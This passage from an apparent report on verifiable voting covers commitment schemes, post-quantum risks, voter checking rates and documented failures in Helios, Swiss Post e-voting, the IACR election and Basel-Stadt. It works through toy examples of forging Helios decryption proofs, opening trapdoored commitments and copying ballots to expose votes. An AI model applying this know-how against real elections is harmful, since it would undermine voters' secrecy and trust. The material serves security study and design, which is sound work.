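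Designers can get close to it by posting commitments instead of encrypted votes. In the small arithmetic, a device can commit to a vote $v$ by picking a random number $r$ and posting the remainder of $3^v \times 2^r$ after division by 23:

| Voter | Vote (secret) | Random number (secret) | Posted commitment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Bob | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Cara | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Dan | 1 | 4 | 2 |
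| Combined | 3 | 17 | 3 |

The officials announce the total, 3, and the sum of the random numbers, 17. Anyone can multiply the four commitments and confirm that the product leaves the same remainder, 3, as 3³ × 2¹⁷. But Dan's commitment of 2 could equally be a vote of 0 with the random number 1. Every commitment fits either vote, so no computer will ever be able to work out a vote from its commitment alone.

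The weakness is now in the count, because a false total can pass the check. A total of 0 with the random number 8 would pass, since 2⁸ also leaves a remainder of 3. With numbers of realistic size, officials can't find such a false opening unless they solve the mathematical problem behind the commitments before they announce the result. Someone who solves it ten years later can't change the outcome and still can't read the votes. The first impossibility theorem doesn't rule out this method, because it applies only when a single total can pass the check. No commitment can provide both perfect secrecy and perfect checkability, because a number that fits every possible vote can't also tie the voter to one of them.

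The officials still need the votes and the random numbers to work out the totals. Cuvelier, Pereira and Peters (2013) designed an encryption method for this. Voters send encrypted ballots to the officials, who keep them private and publish only matching commitments. This increases the computing by a small constant factor. The main drawback is the trust it requires, because a corrupt official who keeps the encrypted ballots, or a spy who recorded them on their way, could decrypt them later. Haines and colleagues call this "practical" everlasting privacy because it protects votes only from people who have nothing but the public record.

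Haines and colleagues reviewed 25 voting protocols designed for everlasting privacy. For simple choices, they found one sound approach that protects votes even from the talliers, as long as not too many of them conspire. For rankings and other complex ballots, every promising protocol required voters to trust all the talliers or election authorities. The promising protocols also left evidence on voters' devices that could serve as a receipt.

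Other systems hide who cast each ballot. *Enhanced Anonymous Credentials for E-Voting Systems* (2025) does this with perfectly hiding commitments, but the voter's two devices must not leak the numbers that open the commitments. Haines and colleagues think it is safer to publish names and hide the votes. Intelligence agencies can't store everything people send over the internet, but they store records of who contacted whom and when, and these could link a voter to an anonymous ballot.

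### Does post-quantum encryption solve the problem?

A large enough quantum computer could break ElGamal using Shor's algorithm. Post-quantum schemes rely on mathematical problems that no known quantum algorithm solves efficiently, but their secrecy still depends on nobody finding such an algorithm. *A Post-Quantum Secure End-to-End Verifiable E-Voting Protocol Based on Multivariate Polynomials* (2025), for example, uses commitments whose strengths are the opposite of those in the table. Someone with unlimited computing power almost certainly couldn't open one to a different vote, but could discover the vote inside.

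Recent discoveries show how hard it is to judge such problems decades ahead. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, though no system in use was affected. In November, Anthropic released a quantum algorithm for problems on structured lattices, the kind of mathematics behind several post-quantum standards from the US agency NIST. Keegan Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the algorithm has an advantage only at sizes far beyond those the standards use. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of cryptographers estimate that breaking even the smallest standardized versions would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, but they expect the attack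 to improve. They advise people to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography and to combine schemes based on different mathematics, so that one discovery doesn't break everything.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so election officials can't tell from the statement whether ElGamal is affected. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies said they will move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027.

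Election officials can switch too, but only for future elections, because they can't re-encrypt copies of old ballots that other people have already made. A mediator that posted encrypted reports would have the same problem. For anything that must stay secret for decades, it would do better to post perfectly hiding commitments and keep the encrypted reports off the public record.

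## Do voters carry out the checks, and do they notice errors?

The protection a verifiable election offers depends on some voters checking their ballots, noticing errors and reporting them. Voters may fail to cast a vote, cast one but never check it, or check it but miss an error or not report it. Most of the evidence on the first two failures comes from real elections. Evidence on the third comes almost entirely from experiments, because researchers can't tamper with a real election to see who reports it.

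### Can people cast a vote?

When Takoma Park used Scantegrity II in November 2009, 1,728 of its 10,934 registered voters (15.8%) took part, though some accounts give 1,722. Two helpers timed 93 of them, and half finished within two and a half minutes. In a rehearsal with volunteers that April, voting had taken about eight minutes, mainly because scanning was slow. Carback and colleagues report that the 271 voters who filled in an exit questionnaire in November found the system easy to use.

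A hand count found 48 votes for mayor, out of 1,681, that the scanner had missed because voters had marked the paper outside the ovals. This can happen with any scanned ballot. Scantegrity II makes voting only slightly harder, because a voter can ignore the codes and still cast a valid ballot.

Laboratory results look much worse. In *Usability of Voter Verifiable, End-to-end Voting Systems* (Acemyan, Kortum and colleagues, 2014), 37 people tried to vote with Helios, Scantegrity II and Prêt à Voter. (Prêt à Voter is a paper system that lists the candidates in a different order on each ballot. The voter marks a choice and detaches the list of names, so the remaining strip doesn't reveal the vote.) Participants successfully cast only 58% of ballots across the three systems, and an even smaller share of their attempts to check a ballot succeeded.

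Yet almost 4,000 people voted with Helios in each round of the Louvain election. They had a lot of help. Nearly 3,000 people practised in a test election beforehand, and the university opened polling stations with staff and working computers, though more than 97% of voters used another computer. The help desk logged about 120 requests over the two rounds, most often from people who had lost their passwords. Adida and colleagues could count the people who voted but not those who tried and gave up, so the election figures probably make Helios look easier to use than it is. Laboratory researchers can record every failure, but their subjects meet an unfamiliar system with no colleague or help desk to ask, so the laboratory figures probably make Helios look harder than it would be for people who used it regularly.

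### How many voters check?

According to MIT News, the big question before the Takoma Park election was whether even 2% of voters would write down their codes and look them up. Sixty-six voters, or 3.8%, did so before the deadline for complaints. Jessie Carpenter, the city clerk, would have liked more. Another 15 or so looked up their codes after the deadline.

Carback and colleagues report that many voters didn't know they could check. Some said they had skipped the instructions because they already knew how to vote. Others had missed the explanation on posters, in the booth, on the ballot and in the town newsletter. Later in the day the team began telling people about the codes as they entered the building, and fewer voters then seemed unaware of them.

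At Louvain, about 30% of voters checked the bulletin board. The organisers had set aside a full day for checking between the vote and the count, and invited everyone to take part. Louvain's voters also belonged to a university, had chosen to register, and didn't have to copy codes by hand in a booth. We can't tell from the figures which of these differences mattered most.

Estonia has the best figures for a national election. Its Information System Authority (RIA), which helps to run internet voting, provides an app for checking that a vote has arrived. RIA's *I-voting* (2025) reports that nearly 10% of internet voters used the app in the 2024 European election, the highest share so far. In the local elections of October 2025, people cast 270,818 of 594,117 votes online, according to the election site Valimised.ee. At the same rate, about 27,000 of those voters would have checked. Swiss servers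 can't produce a comparable figure because voters there compare the return codes by eye. The servers record that a voter confirmed the vote, but not whether the voter looked at the code first.

Two small American elections tested ElectionGuard, free software from Microsoft that makes an encrypted copy of each ballot. In both, voters received a confirmation code to look up later and could run a Benaloh challenge. In November 2022, voters in one district of Preston, Idaho, could choose between a scanner with ElectionGuard and an ordinary ballot box. ElectionGuard's *End-to-End Verifiability in Real-World Elections* (2023) reports that 111 of more than 240 voters chose the scanner. Of the 65 scanner users interviewed as they left, 73% said they planned to use their code and another 23% said they might.

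Kropf and Mikkelsen (2024), in *ElectionGuard 2023 Trial in College Park, Maryland*, surveyed 230 residents, about 127 of whom had voted in person. Of these in-person voters, 26% (32 people) said they had tried to look up their code, and 26 of them said they had succeeded. The rate for the whole town was probably lower, since people chose whether to answer the survey and 90% of those who did said they vote in every election. The Center for Civic Design's *ElectionGuard in College Park, Maryland* reports that many voters didn't realise anything was different about the election.

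| Election | Share who checked | What the figure counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Takoma Park rehearsal, April 2009 | 31% | Volunteers who looked up their votes online |
| Takoma Park, November 2009 | 3.8% | Ballots looked up before the deadline |
| Louvain, 2009 | About 30% | Voters who checked the board on the audit day |
| College Park, 2023 | 26% | In-person voters in a survey who said they had tried |
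| Estonia, 2024 | Nearly 10% | Internet voters who used the checking app |

The fall from 31% to 3.8% in the same town suggests that rehearsals overstate how many voters will carry out the checks. People who volunteer to try a new voting system are probably much more curious about it than the average voter.

All these figures are for checks that a ballot reached the record unaltered, though in Scantegrity II the same look-up also helps to show that the scanner read the right vote. The Benaloh challenge takes more effort, and there is much less evidence about how often voters use it. The Preston team hoped that at least 1% of voters would challenge a ballot. In College Park, 13% of the in-person voters surveyed said that they had. A voter who challenges a ballot can catch an error only by looking at its contents, which ElectionGuard publishes on a website after the election. Only four people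 went there to see whether the machine had recorded their choices correctly.

### Do voters notice errors, and do they report them?

Server logs don't show whether voters would notice an error. Nobody is known to have altered votes in these elections, so the people who checked presumably saw correct records. The logs also don't show whether visitors to the website compared the codes carefully.

To learn whether voters notice errors, researchers have to alter votes on purpose. Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues (2020) did so in *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*. A ballot-marking device is a touchscreen that prints the voter's choices on paper, which the voter then feeds into a scanner. The researchers set up a realistic polling place for 241 participants and reprogrammed real machines to put one error on every printout. Among participants who received no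 special prompting, only 40% looked over the printout, and 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong.

Participants noticed more errors when a poll worker told them to review the printout, or when they had a written list of the candidates they were supposed to vote for. The researchers still doubted that this improvement would be enough to protect a close election. In *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020) conclude that most voters can spot a changed ballot if they examine it, but that most don't examine it.

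This was about the easiest check to ask of a voter, with no codes, no second device and no wait until after the election. It also shows why surveys can mislead. In College Park, 96% of voters said they had reviewed their votes at the scanner and seen no problem. The scanner displayed their choices on a screen, which may have encouraged them to look, but some probably just glanced at it and pressed the button.

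The experiment also has weaknesses. Participants had nothing at stake, and some may have blamed themselves for the error or thought it didn't matter in a mock election. A voter who cares about a particular race would probably look harder at it. But people who know researchers are watching may be more careful than usual. Telling participants whom to vote for lets researchers know for certain which printouts are wrong, but it also gives participants a list to check the printout against, and most real voters don't carry such a list.

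A specific warning seems to help more than a general invitation to check. In the Boston study of fake credentials, far more people reported a dishonest kiosk if a video had shown them how to spot one. An Estonian incident also suggests that people act when they know exactly what is wrong. According to the blog gafgaf.infoaed.ee (2023), some internet voters in the 2023 election saw the candidate list for the wrong district, and 63 of them cast votes that were presumably invalid. After officials told them to vote again, 59 did so online, one did so on paper, and three did nothing. But officials had to know about the error before they could warn anyone, and corrupt officials would not send such a warning.

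### Are a few random checkers enough?

The usual reply to low rates of checking is that an election doesn't need many checkers. Carback and colleagues argue that the 66 checkers in Takoma Park would very probably have caught any fraud large enough to change the outcome.

For the mayor's race, they are right. The winner had 1,000 votes and the runner-up 664, so an attacker would have had to switch 169 votes. If the 66 checkers were a random sample of voters, the chance that none of them held a switched ballot was about one in a thousand. The argument is weaker for the council seat in Ward 6, where the candidates had 138 and 61 votes. Switching 39 votes would have reversed that result. At the town's overall rate of checking, only seven or eight people in the ward would have looked up their codes, and there was roughly a one-in-five chance that they would all have missed the fraud. (The hand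 count gave Takoma Park a second line of defence.)

Even the calculation for mayor assumes that an attacker can't tell who will check. The Louvain organisers realised that their web server's logs showed which voters had opened their receipts. A dishonest organiser could have waited until the end of the audit day and then altered only the ballots nobody had looked at. To prevent this, the organisers published a signed copy of the entire board before the audit began, so that any later change would show.

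Takoma Park had a more obvious gap in 2009, when people who voted by post received ballots without the number needed to look up their codes. The designers left it out because they feared that someone with time and equipment could expose the hidden codes at home and make false accusations of fraud. The website listed postal ballots like the others, so outsiders couldn't tell them apart, but anyone who handled the envelopes knew which ballots no voter would check. For the next election, in November 2011, the town used an extension called Remotegrity, which Zagórski and colleagues designed to give absentee voters protection similar to that in the polling station.

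The calculation also assumes that everyone who sees a wrong code reports it. If only half of the checkers in Ward 6 reported it, the chance of getting away with the fraud would rise from about 20% to between 40% and 50%. Some people will doubt their own handwriting or memory, and others will decide that one vote isn't worth the trouble.

Finally, a voter's report of an error is only useful if somebody believes it. In Takoma Park, the only person who complained about a code had written down a 0 where the website showed an 8. He thought he had probably misread it, and asked the town to print the codes more clearly. He added that a less trusting person would have taken the mismatch as proof of fraud. The auditors later confirmed that the published codes matched the commitments made before the election, so he had very probably misread it.

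At Louvain, seven people complained over the two rounds. Some admitted that they had missed the vote and were using the audit day to cast a late ballot, some were curious about what would happen, and some had mixed up their receipts. The university could compare each complaint with signed receipts and server logs, and it dismissed them all. Adida and colleagues had heard the fear that verifiable elections would produce an overwhelming number of complaints, and were surprised at how easy these were to settle.

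Without such evidence, officials could easily mistake real complaints for voter error. Suppose 100,000 people use ballot-marking devices and the true winner leads by one percentage point, so an attacker has to switch about 500 votes to change the result. If 6.6% of the affected voters complain, as in the experiment, officials will hear from 33 people, or about one voter in 3,000. Takoma Park received one mistaken complaint from 1,728 voters, and Louvain received seven from about 8,000 ballots, so both had a higher rate of complaints with no sign of fraud. The systems are too different to compare precisely, but officials who received those 33 complaints could reasonably suspect voter error. They also couldn't check, because a printout with the wrong name looks the same whether the machine or the voter chose that name.

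Dishonest officials have an even easier excuse when people vote at home. Zagórski and colleagues point out that an election authority caught cheating could blame malicious software on the voter's own computer. A few random checkers are therefore enough only if one well-documented complaint can prove that something went wrong. Codes that the voter couldn't have guessed come much closer to proof than the voter's word does.

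In a mediation between two companies, each side would have to check its own report every time, or pay someone to do it, because it couldn't rely on many other people to do the checking. The companies would have a stronger reason to check than most voters do, since a false report could harm them badly, while a single altered vote seldom changes anything for the person who cast it.

### Would people do better with a system they understand?

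Kropf and Mikkelsen asked College Park voters what they thought ElectionGuard did, and sorted 91 answers. Fourteen people had no idea and another 15 were wrong, including one who feared it might expose their choices to the internet. Most of the rest knew it had something to do with confirming that a vote had counted. One respondent, who knew the system used homomorphic cryptography, complained that voters end up reading on a web page that their vote counted, and asked, "why do I trust the webpage even if I trust the math?"

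Anyone can write a program to check the published data, so cryptographers would say that nobody has to trust that page. The research organisation MITRE wrote such a program for Preston, and an independent company wrote one for Louvain. But a voter who can't read these programs has to trust whoever wrote them instead of the election office.

Longer explanations don't necessarily make voters more willing to take part. In Preston, fewer voters turned ElectionGuard down when poll workers stressed how similar it was to ordinary voting than when they explained the whole process, and the shortest texts worked best. Brief explanations are sensible for keeping a queue moving, but these results give organisers a reason to leave out what voters would need to know to carry out a challenge properly.

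Gat thinks this approach is a dead end. Gat reads the 2009 German court ruling as disqualifying systems that rely on complex cryptography, because citizens can't check them without expert knowledge. Gat also cites a study by Haney and colleagues, in which experts worried that the public would see verifiable voting as a "black box" and that telling people to trust the mathematics wouldn't win real confidence. Gat's alternative is a standard called software-free verification, under which voters must be able to confirm their own vote and the total in a reasonable amount of time, even if every program they use for checking is malicious.

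Officials would meet this standard by publishing the pseudonyms from Gat's lottery machine, with their votes, in lists that people can count by hand. Each list would hold about 5,000 votes, grouped by candidate and numbered in order, so anyone could check its totals in an afternoon. The list totals would add up, level by level, to the national result. A country with five million voters would have about 1,000 lists, so no one person could count them all. But a citizen could understand what the other counters were doing and repeat any part of it, which is not true of a zero-knowledge proof.

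Gat wants a check that the average voter is likely to perform. The ballot-marking experiment gives reason to doubt that simplicity is enough, since a printed list of names is easy to understand and 60% of the unprompted participants still didn't look at theirs. Gat's system takes more work than reading a printout, because voters have to compare numbers in the booth, keep a receipt and look it up later. It would probably help people recognise an error and explain it to others, but there is little evidence that it would make many more of them check.

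Understanding may matter more for whether people accept the result. When Kropf and Mikkelsen asked which features were important for transparency, 89% of respondents chose the ability of independent organisations to verify the result, 78% chose being able to confirm that their own ballot counted, and 68% chose being able to test the machine themselves. Many people seem willing to leave the checking to others, provided those others are independent of the election office.

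Confidence is a poor measure of whether voters check. Of the College Park respondents, 49% said ElectionGuard had made them more confident in the town's elections, although far fewer had tried to use it. In Preston, ElectionGuard found that being able to check was enough to reassure some voters, whether or not they visited the website. A fraudulent system that printed meaningless codes might have reassured those voters just as well.

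## How have verifiable elections failed, and could the failures be traced?

Researchers have found serious flaws in Helios, in Swiss internet voting and in several other systems, mostly by reading specifications and source code. No attacker is known to have used one of these flaws to change a real result. In two recent votes, one held by cryptographers and one by a Swiss canton, nobody could count the ballots because officials had lost access to a secret needed for decryption.

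### Copied ballots

Helios posts encrypted ballots where anyone can copy them. Véronique Cortier and Ben Smyth found that a voter can learn someone else's vote by casting a copy of it. Cortier and Kremer (2012), in *D4.3 Results on a real life case study*, explain the attack with three voters, Alice, Bob and Mallory. Mallory can't read Alice's encrypted ballot, but she submits a copy as her own. Alice's vote then counts twice, as in Roenne's attack, so the result reveals how Alice voted. The researchers carried out the attack on the real Helios software in a mock election.

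In a larger election, one extra vote would be too small to notice in the total, so Mallory would need accomplices willing to give up their own votes. For example, 15 people at a small polling station could all cast copies of Alice's ballot. If she voted for a minor candidate who normally gets about five votes there, the jump to 20 would reveal her choice. Cortier and Smyth studied French legislative elections and concluded that the threat was plausible.

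Rejecting any ballot that matches an earlier one is not enough, because Mallory can disguise her copy. The answers in a ballot's validity proof are exponents, and in the small arithmetic used earlier, exponents wrap around at 22. If one of the answers is 13, Mallory can change it to 35, which gives the ballot a different fingerprint. The proof still passes unless the software rejects answers that large. Cortier and Smyth therefore had Helios look for disguised copies as well as exact ones, and proved that the repaired version keeps votes secret in a formal model. Anyone who knows what to look for can trace the copy afterwards, since it stays on the board as Mallory's ballot, but by then she has learned Alice's vote.

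### Proofs that accepted false claims

The first versions of Helios left the claim being proved out of the hash that produces a proof's challenge. David Bernhard, Olivier Pereira and Bogdan Warinschi described the consequences in *How Not to Prove Yourself* (2012).

In the earlier count of four votes, the trustee with private key 2 turned the combined 13 into 8, and the total was three votes for yes. Here is how that trustee could have proved a false result:

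1. The trustee picks 7 and publishes 17 as the first opening value, as before. The second should be 9, but the trustee publishes 4.
2. The hash of 17 and 4 gives the challenge, say 3.
3. The trustee answers 7 + 3 × 2 = 13. This passes the first test, because 5¹³ matches 17 × 2³.
4. The second test compares 13¹³, which leaves 8, with 4 × $d^3$, where $d$ is the trustee's decryption result. The trustee looks for a $d$ that fits and finds 16, since 16³ leaves 2.

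The trustee announces 16 instead of 8, the proof passes, and the total falls from three to one. This works because the trustee can choose $d$ after learning the challenge. If the hash also covers $d$, changing $d$ changes the challenge.

With numbers of realistic size, the false total would almost always be absurdly large. A trustee could avoid this by working with an accomplice who controls the voters' software and so knows their random numbers. The two could then cast one last ballot, choosing its random number to make the false total whatever they want.

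The short hash also let Mallory better disguise her copy of Alice's vote. She could multiply Alice's ballot by an encryption of zero and adjust the answers in the proof to match. Her encrypted vote would then look different from Alice's, so a search for repeated encrypted votes would miss it.

A forged decryption proof of this kind looks just like a genuine one. If people doubt an old result, the trustees can settle the matter by publishing new proofs with the full hash, but only if they still have their keys, which they should have destroyed to protect secrecy.

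In 2019, Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague found another way to forge proofs, in a system that the company Scytl had built for Swiss Post. Its servers proved their shuffles with Bayer and Groth's method, which relies on commitments. The small commitments used earlier have the form $3^v \times 2^r$, and they bind whoever makes them only if that person doesn't know which power of 2 equals 3. The Swiss code let the server generate such bases itself, without requiring proof that it hadn't kept the secret relation between them.

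In the small arithmetic, 2⁸ leaves 3. Bob committed to a vote of 0 with the random number 5 and posted 9. Anyone who knows the exponent 8 can also open his commitment as a vote of 1 with the random number 8, because 3 × 2⁸ also leaves 9. A server that knew the exponent could have replaced votes during the shuffle and still passed every check. Deriving the bases from a public text by a fixed procedure prevents this, because nobody then knows how the bases are related.

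Lewis, Pereira and Teague also found that the system's decryption proofs left part of the claim out of the hash, seven years after the warning about Helios. A cheating server could have turned valid votes into nonsense that officials would not count. Briefly's *Swiss e-vote snafu leaves 2048 ballots unreadable* reports that Switzerland scrapped its earlier attempt at internet voting in 2019 after researchers found flaws in the source code.

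Swiss Post now runs a new system and invites hackers to attack it every year. Netzwoche's *Ethische Hacker finden 6 Bugs im E-Voting-System der Post* (2026) gives the results for July 2026. Visitors from 5,479 internet addresses, about twice as many as the year before, accessed the test system and sent in 85 reports. Swiss Post confirmed six and paid 38,000 francs in rewards. It rated one flaw as high risk because the flaw could have disrupted the voting server, but said votes already cast were not in danger. According to Swiss IT Magazine's *Post startet neue Runde für Intrusion Tests am E-Voting-System*, the 2026 round also included a limited programme with some defences relaxed.

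These results are reassuring about break-ins over the internet. But a three-week attack on servers would probably not expose a flaw like those of 2019, which people found by comparing the code with the mathematics. Baloglu, Bursuc and colleagues (2025) consider the new system one of the most advanced in political use, but argue that it still needs machine-checked security proofs and better protection against corruption of the setup component, which prepares the election.

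Even a complete hash isn't always enough. In *How to Prove False Statements* (2025), Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov attacked a popular type of proof that somebody ran a program correctly. Their attacker writes the program and builds into it the same hash function that generates the challenges. The program can then calculate its own challenges, so the attacker can prepare a false result that passes them. For any program and any desired output, the attacker can construct a second program that always behaves like the first, and a valid-looking proof that it produced that output.

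The attack matters to a mediator that wants to prove it ran a complicated recommendation rule correctly. The parties would have to inspect the program's code, because a rigged version could pass every test of its behaviour. The attack doesn't affect the simple proofs in Helios, which concern fixed equations rather than a program an attacker could write.

### Different records for different voters

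Giving two like-minded voters the same pseudonym is called a clash attack. Ralf Küsters, Tomasz Truderung and Andreas Vogt named it in 2012 and showed that it also works on encrypted ballots, including those in a variant of Helios that posts aliases instead of voters' names.

Suppose Ann and Cara both vote yes. A corrupt server gives them the same alias, and a corrupt voting page encrypts both votes with the random number 3. Both votes become the pair 10 and 7, so Ann and Cara get the same fingerprint and later find it on the board. The server can then post a "no" in place of Cara's ballot. The Benaloh challenge doesn't help if the page also repeats its random numbers for opened ballots, because every ballot correctly contains the voter's choice. Ann and Cara would discover the fraud only if they compared receipts.

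Posting real names prevents this, because Cara then looks for a ballot beside her own name, but it also reveals to everyone that she voted. Another fix is to let each voter add some random characters of their own to the encryption, so that two honest voters almost never produce the same encrypted ballot.

Names don't help against a server that shows each voter a different bulletin board. Rausch, Huber and Küsters report in *Verifiable E-Voting with a Trustless Bulletin Board* that Hirschi and colleagues found Helios, Belenios and Civitas all vulnerable to such attacks. The audits that Helios and Belenios recommend don't catch all of these attacks.

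Designers can prevent the attack by spreading the board over several servers and requiring a set number of them to agree, but then voters must trust that enough of those servers are honest. Rausch and colleagues instead rely on accountability, meaning that if something goes wrong, the evidence identifies a party that misbehaved. For example, a board can sign every copy it hands out. If Ann and Cara hold signed copies that contradict each other, anyone can verify the signatures and see that the board cheated.

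The comparison has to allow for honest delays. If Cara reads the board a minute before Ann, she may see fewer ballots. Their copies contradict each other only if Cara's list doesn't match the beginning of Ann's. Rausch and colleagues built a voting system, ABBOVE, in which voters and observers reject the result if anyone produces evidence of such a contradiction. They proved that outsiders can verify its result even if every server running the board is corrupt, provided the board is accountable in this sense.

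The evidence may come too late to protect secrecy, because a corrupt board can expose Alice's vote by dropping everyone else's. Rausch and colleagues can prove vote secrecy only against attackers who avoid the risk of getting caught. That assumption may be reasonable for a company that could lose its contract, but it is much less so for a foreign intelligence service.

### Lost keys and the choice of threshold

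The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) annulled its 2025 election, which was meant to fill seven posts. After a month of voting, two of the three trustees had supplied their part of the decryption, but the third, Moti Yung, had lost his key. In an announcement relayed by Gutmann (2025) in *When your security is too secure*, the association called the loss an honest mistake and said that recovering the result was technically impossible. According to heise online's *WTF*, Yung resigned as trustee and the association started a new election at once. The association also promised a clear procedure for looking after keys.

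The old rule, which required all three keys, made sure that no two trustees could read the votes. The new rule requires only two keys and so gives that up. If each trustee independently loses a key with probability $p$, the chance of failure is

$$1-(1-p)^3 \quad\text{if all three must take part, and}\quad 3p^2(1-p)+p^3 \quad\text{if two are enough.}$$

Suppose $p$ is 1%, and suppose each trustee is also willing to break secrecy with probability 1%:

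| Trustees needed | Chance that nobody can count the votes | Chance that corrupt trustees can read them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 of 3 | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.001% |

Requiring two of the three keys instead of all three makes a failed election 100 times less likely and a breach of secrecy about 300 times more likely. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse a breach would be. A failed count is obvious, and the association could vote again, but two trustees who secretly decrypted everyone's ballots might never be caught. Requiring three of five keys would make both problems less likely than requiring two of three, but the association would have to find five reliable people.

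In *REACTIVE*, Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira describe simpler ways to guard against a lost key. Three trustees at a table can each give a copy of their key to the person on their left. Any two of them then hold all three keys, which has the same effect as a two-of-three rule. A true threshold system is more flexible, but the trustees must exchange secret shares over several rounds. The simple version takes about a dozen lines of code, which an expert can read during the ceremony, while the threshold code is long enough to make even an expert uneasy.

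A threshold scheme is also easier to get wrong. Benaloh and colleagues found a flaw in a published method that let two dishonest trustees out of three choose the election key themselves and decrypt everything without the third. The method came with a proof that was supposed to cover dishonest majorities. Belenios cited that method as the basis for its security. It escaped the flaw only because its software requires an extra proof from each trustee, which the published method had left out.

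The percentages in the table also assume that trustees act independently, which Benaloh and colleagues doubt. Trustees usually run the same software on equipment someone else supplied, and press the buttons they are told to. If that software leaks keys, it can leak all of them at once, whatever the threshold.

Decryption keys can also be lost at the same time. In March 2026, the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt couldn't decrypt 2,048 electronic votes in a federal referendum. About 10,300 citizens living abroad could vote electronically, according to Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026).

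The Canton of Neuchâtel's *Incident à Bâle-Ville* (2026) reports that five other cantons reviewed their procedures after the Basel incident. Decryption needs two passwords of 50 random characters, one held by the election administrators and the other by an electoral board. Officials store each password on three USB sticks, which unlock with a PIN and erase themselves after ten wrong attempts. Officials also rehearse a decryption before voting starts. In Basel, nobody could recover the administrators' password.

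A Basel spokesman said officials had tried three sticks with the correct code and none had worked. A member of the cantonal parliament, the Grosser Rat Basel-Stadt, complained of conflicting accounts of how many sticks had failed. If each stick independently had a 1% chance of failing, all three would fail about once in a million times, so a common cause seems far more likely.

Reversemode's *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery* (2026), by a security researcher who has found flaws in the Swiss Post system, suggests that somebody with access to the sticks entered wrong PINs on purpose. This is a guess, and a fault shared by all three sticks or a mistake when officials set them up would also explain the failure. Swissinfo's *Basel e-voting glitch leaves 2,000 votes uncounted* reports that prosecutors found indications that justified an initial suspicion of electoral fraud. In June the other cantons were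 still waiting for the results of an outside investigation.

Failure is much more likely when a single event can destroy every key. If the chance of such an event is 0.5%, a two-of-three rule fails about 0.53% of the time instead of 0.03%. Adding trustees barely helps, but storing the keys in different ways does. The cantons now keep another copy of the administrators' password on an offline computer, and those with older sticks decided to replace all three. They are also considering a standard backup rule of at least three copies on two kinds of media, with one copy in another building. However, the offline computer stays in a safe under the administrators' control, so it may be no better protected than the sticks against a fire or two dishonest insiders.

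### Who is believed when a voter says a check failed?

If a proof about the count fails, everyone who runs the verification software sees the same failure. The failed proof also identifies who is responsible, because each server signs its own shuffle and each trustee proves their own part of the decryption. But a voter who says their ballot is missing or wrong may have no evidence.

In *Dispute Resolution in Voting* (2020), David Basin, Saša Radomirović and Lara Schmid studied disputes between voters and election officials. They want any outsider to be able to decide who is right, even though either side may lie. They also require that an honest voter have the necessary evidence by the end of the election, because officials could otherwise stall until the evidence no longer mattered.

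Signed receipts settle some disputes. If the server signs the fingerprint of every ballot it accepts, a voter whose ballot is missing from the board can use the signed receipt to prove that the server broke the rules. Because a claim to have cast a ballot proves nothing without a receipt, the receipts also protect honest officials against invented complaints, as they did at Louvain.

But a dishonest server can ignore a ballot and send no reply. To an outsider, this looks the same as a voter who never sent a ballot or a connection that failed. The accountable board of Rausch and colleagues has the same gap, because it exposes contradictory records but can't prove that a missing ballot ever arrived. A polling station offers a better remedy, since other people can watch the voter hand over the ballot. Online voters can try again in front of a witness or use another channel, if they still have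 time.

A Helios voter who finds the wrong name in a challenged ballot can't prove who is at fault, while Scantegrity II's hard-to-guess codes give the voter some evidence. Finding out who is at fault is less urgent in the Swiss system, because a voter who sees the wrong return code hasn't confirmed the vote yet and can vote on paper instead. Officials can allow this without knowing whether the voter, the computer or the printer made the mistake, but they need to find out if they want to stop it from happening to others.

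Even good evidence may identify only the key used to commit fraud, not the person who used it. If two contradictory bulletin boards carry the same server's signature, the operator may have cheated or a hacker may have stolen the signing key. Designers can make operators liable either way, which gives operators a reason to guard their keys.

### Detecting an error and recovering from it

In 2006, Ronald Rivest and John Wack proposed a standard called software independence. A voting system meets it if an undetected fault in its software can't cause an undetectable change in the outcome. Under their stronger version, officials must also be able to correct the outcome without rerunning the election.

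Takoma Park's paper ballots came close to the stronger version. If the published codes had exposed a faulty scanner, officials could have counted the paper by hand, as they did anyway. Helios has no paper, so if an audit shows that the server replaced 200 ballots, nobody may be able to reconstruct what those voters wanted, and a new vote may be the only remedy.

The standard requires only that people could detect an error, and most voters in the ballot-marking experiment described earlier didn't report one. In *Ballot-Marking Devices Cannot Ensure the Will of the Voters*, Andrew Appel, Richard DeMillo and Philip Stark (2020) argue that a voting system should also be contestable and defensible. It is contestable if it produces public evidence that the result is unreliable whenever its software changes the outcome, and defensible if officials can prove that a correct outcome is correct. Ballot-marking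 devices are neither, because a printout with the wrong name on it doesn't show whether the voter or the machine made the mistake. Officials then have to choose between ignoring complaints that may be true and letting a losing candidate's supporters overturn an election by complaining.

Recovering from a failure is much easier before the votes are counted. Louvain held its audit day while the ballots were still encrypted, so officials could have corrected a mistake without knowing whom the correction would help. The IACR had the same advantage by luck. Nobody had seen the first result, so when the members voted again, no candidate knew who had been ahead in the first vote.

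Basel discovered its problem three days before polling day, which was too late for many voters abroad. Christine D'Souza, a former local politician living in France, told Swissinfo that the canton had informed voters too late for her to vote again. Her vote wasn't counted, even though it was safely encrypted and every part of the Swiss Post system had worked. The missing votes couldn't have changed the national result, so there was no need to repeat the referendum. The canton suspended electronic voting until the end of 2026.

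## Can ballots or cryptography take the place of a mediator?

Election designers collect evidence about the people who run the count. Players who distrust a mediator can go further and try to replace the mediator. They can draw the advice themselves, either with encrypted lists or at a table with envelopes and a shuffling machine. But they can then quit halfway or signal to each other, which they couldn't do with a mediator who talked to each of them alone.

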